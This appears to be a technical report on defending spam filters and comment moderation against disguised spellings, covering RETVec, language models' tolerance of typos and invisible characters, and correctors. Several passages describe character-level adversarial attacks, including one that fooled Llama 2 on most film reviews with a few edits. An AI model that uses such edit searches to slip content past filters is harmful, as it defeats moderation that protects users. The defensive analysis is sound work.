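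Google reported that putting RETVec into Gmail's spam filter raised the spam detection rate by 38% and cut false alarms by 19.4%. These are large gains in real use, but the comparison was with Gmail's previous way of representing text, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from resisting typos. An attacker can still search for a misspelling whose vector is far from the original word's. RETVec is worth considering for anyone already training a classifier, but it can't be added to one that has already been trained.

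### Using a large language model as the classifier

A large language model can classify text from an instruction alone, and it may cope with misspellings well enough to need no separate defence. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, tested 18 open models with typos that imitate keyboard slips. The task closest to ordinary classification was deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The Qwen models' accuracy on this task hardly changed with one typo for every ten words, and the OLMo models lost less than 10 points even with seven. Accuracy fell more on mathematics problems, with Qwen's dropping from about 40% to 27% at the highest rate.

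Some models can handle far stranger text. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) wanted to stop students from pasting exam questions into chatbots, so they inserted invisible characters after every visible one (*On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*). The table gives the models' accuracy on school mathematics problems.

| Model | Clean | One invisible character after each | Three after each |
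|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4 | 88.5 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 95.6 | 57.5 | 2.2 |

Telling Qwen3-30B to remove the noise before solving the problem, in effect using the model as its own denoiser, raised its accuracy with one invisible character from 57.5% to 72.8%. A one-line rule that deletes invisible characters would do better with almost no computation, so these results are useful mainly for measuring how much corruption the models can tolerate.

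Part of the explanation is that language models rebuild words internally. Yang, Yang and colleagues tested this in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (March 2026) by giving three models correctly spelt questions split into single characters. At each layer, they compared the hidden states with the model's stored representations of whole tokens, and counted a token as recovered if it was among the five closest matches at any position. At the best layer, the models recovered 51% to 97% of the original tokens.

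Yang and colleagues then tested whether the models use these rebuilt words. Removing the recovered word's direction from the hidden states, starting in the early layers, reduced accuracy substantially. Removing it only in later layers had little effect, presumably because the model had already used the information. Blocking attention between characters of the same word in the early layers reduced both recovery and accuracy.

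This is good evidence that the models contain something like a denoiser for split words. It doesn't show that they can undo misspellings, since every character was correct and in the right order. The recovery score also doesn't predict how accurate a model will be. Llama-3.2-3B recovered more tokens than Qwen2.5-7B, yet splitting lowered its accuracy by over 30 points, compared with 2 to 9 points for Qwen.

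Tolerating random noise also doesn't protect a classifier against an attack that searches for damaging edits. Abad Rocamora and colleagues used a faster version of Charmer to attack the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 as it classified film reviews. The attack succeeded on 95.47% of the reviews, with an average of 2.55 edits. Current models are far ahead of Llama 2 and would probably be harder to fool, but we can't tell how much harder from their scores on random typos.

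### Correcting text for a language model

*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* includes an August 2026 test of whether correcting the text first still helps a language model that already tolerates misspellings. The corrector checked for three signs of a typo: a rare or unknown word, a word that a small language model found unlikely in its context, and a word that the tokeniser split into unusually many pieces. If at least two were present, it applied the study's dictionary lookup, which restored 67% of the corrupted words.

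The test used the study's four smaller models on school mathematics problems and yes-or-no questions about a passage, with two neighbouring letters swapped in 10% of the words. The corrector did not recover a statistically significant part of the lost accuracy in any of the eight combinations of model and task, and it significantly reduced accuracy in one.

Restoring two thirds of the corrupted words still leaves most problems with at least one error. A 50-word problem would have about five corrupted words, and if each has a 67% chance of being restored, all five are restored only 13% of the time. Wrong corrections can also be worse than typos, because they replace a visibly odd word, which keeps some of the original letters that the model can use, with a dictionary word that looks normal. In a related test on Llama-3.1-8B, reducing the model's attention to unusual fragments lowered its mathematics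 accuracy by up to 31 points, which suggests that the fragments carried useful information.

The result is more convincing for mathematics than for the reading questions. Swapped letters had lowered the models' mathematics scores by 14 to 34 points, so a large recovery would have been easy to see. They had lowered the reading scores by only 4 to 10 points, and with 100 questions for each combination, even a fairly good corrector could have failed to produce a significant gain.

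Neither task is much like spam filtering or moderation, where a text often contains several clues to its label and no single number decides the answer. The corrector was also a dictionary lookup, and a neural denoiser that uses context should restore more words. The test therefore doesn't rule out denoising for classification, but it is a good reason to compare a language model's accuracy with and without a corrector before putting one in front of it.

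Extra reasoning isn't a reliable substitute for correcting the text. In the same study, GPT-5.4 answered 88% of clean reading questions correctly, and 77% when 10% of the words had keyboard typos. With extended reasoning, its accuracy fell from 89% to 70%. Each figure comes from 100 questions, so the difference between the results with and without extended reasoning is uncertain, but there is no sign that reasoning helped.

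### A decision procedure

Rules for invisible and look-alike characters come first, whichever defence a builder chooses. After that, the choice depends on four questions.

1. **Does anyone need a guarantee?** If so, a denoiser alone won't do. Random deletion suits long texts with many clues to the label, provided the service can afford a thousand or more runs per text. Robust encodings, which give easily confused words the same token, are much cheaper to run but protect only against the edits they were built for. If nobody needs proof, the loss of accuracy or speed is hard to justify.
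2. **Who is the likely attacker?** If the errors are accidental, the builder should first measure how much harm they do, since a modern classifier may need no defence or only a spelling corrector. If people disguise words by hand, real examples of their disguises are the most useful training data. If someone can search with repeated queries, the builder should prefer adversarial training, hide the confidence scores and limit the number of queries.
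3. **Can the builder retrain the classifier?** If so, adversarial training with a strong character-level attack is the best starting point, because it has the better results against unrestricted edits and adds no delay. If not, a denoiser is usually the most practical choice.
4. **How costly are errors on clean text?** The builder should measure the clean cost and the gain under attack, then compare the break-even share of attacks with the share the service actually receives. If attacks are too rare, a milder defence or none at all is better.

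### A spam filter

An email provider usually owns its spam filter and retrains it regularly, so it can use adversarial training. A guarantee has little value here because a spammer who writes the whole message can easily change more than the six words it covers. The emails in the *AdaptDel* test averaged 228 words. Labelling a million emails with the guarantee would also take a billion runs of the classifier.

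Spammers can open accounts with the provider and test which messages get through, so the filter has to withstand attackers who keep searching for disguises that work. The provider should therefore attack the current filter during each round of training and include disguised versions of both spam and legitimate mail. If only the spam is disguised, the filter may learn that any odd spelling means spam. RETVec is a sensible option for encoding the filter's input, given its results at Gmail.

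The main risk is losing legitimate mail. With the film-review figures, adversarial training does more good than harm once more than 12.6% of inputs are attacks, if all errors are equally harmful. If an error on a clean email does ten times as much harm as one on an attack, that threshold rises to 59%. The loss of accuracy on clean email is probably smaller than on single-sentence reviews, because emails contain more clues. The provider can check this by setting each version of the filter to block the same small share of legitimate mail, then comparing how much disguised spam each one catches.

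For this provider, a denoiser is worth adding as a second line of defence if disguised words still get through after retraining. The provider should then train the filter on both raw and denoised text.

### A comment moderation service

Suppose a website sends its comments to a commercial toxicity classifier that it can't retrain, which rules out adversarial training and RETVec. Most of its attackers are ordinary users who write "stuppppid" or "st*pid" and try another spelling if the comment disappears. A denoiser trained on disguised spellings from the site's own removed comments suits this case well.

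The difficulty is the errors a denoiser causes on undisguised comments, because most comments are harmless and many contain names, slang or dialect. Suppose the site receives a million comments a day and 2% contain disguised words. If the word recogniser worked as well as it did on film reviews under a one-edit attack, the pass-through fallback would correct about 4,400 labels on disguised comments and introduce about 4,900 errors on the rest. The neutral-word fallback would correct about 5,800 and introduce about 19,600. Pass-through would be worth using only if a missed insult were somewhat worse for the site than a wrongly removed comment, and the neutral word only if it were more than three times as bad.

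The site can avoid most of this damage by classifying both the raw and the denoised comment. It acts on the label if the two agree, and otherwise sends the comment to a moderator, who sees both versions. On the same figures, moderators would review at least 9,300 comments a day. A large language model could make the first decision on those comments from the raw text and pass only the uncertain ones to moderators. Running it on 1% of the traffic is affordable.

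This arrangement would work less well against an organised group that searches for spellings the system misses. Both labels can be wrong in the same way, in which case the comment never reaches a moderator. If the site sees signs of such a search, it should limit repeated attempts from the same accounts and ask the supplier for a classifier trained against character-level attacks.
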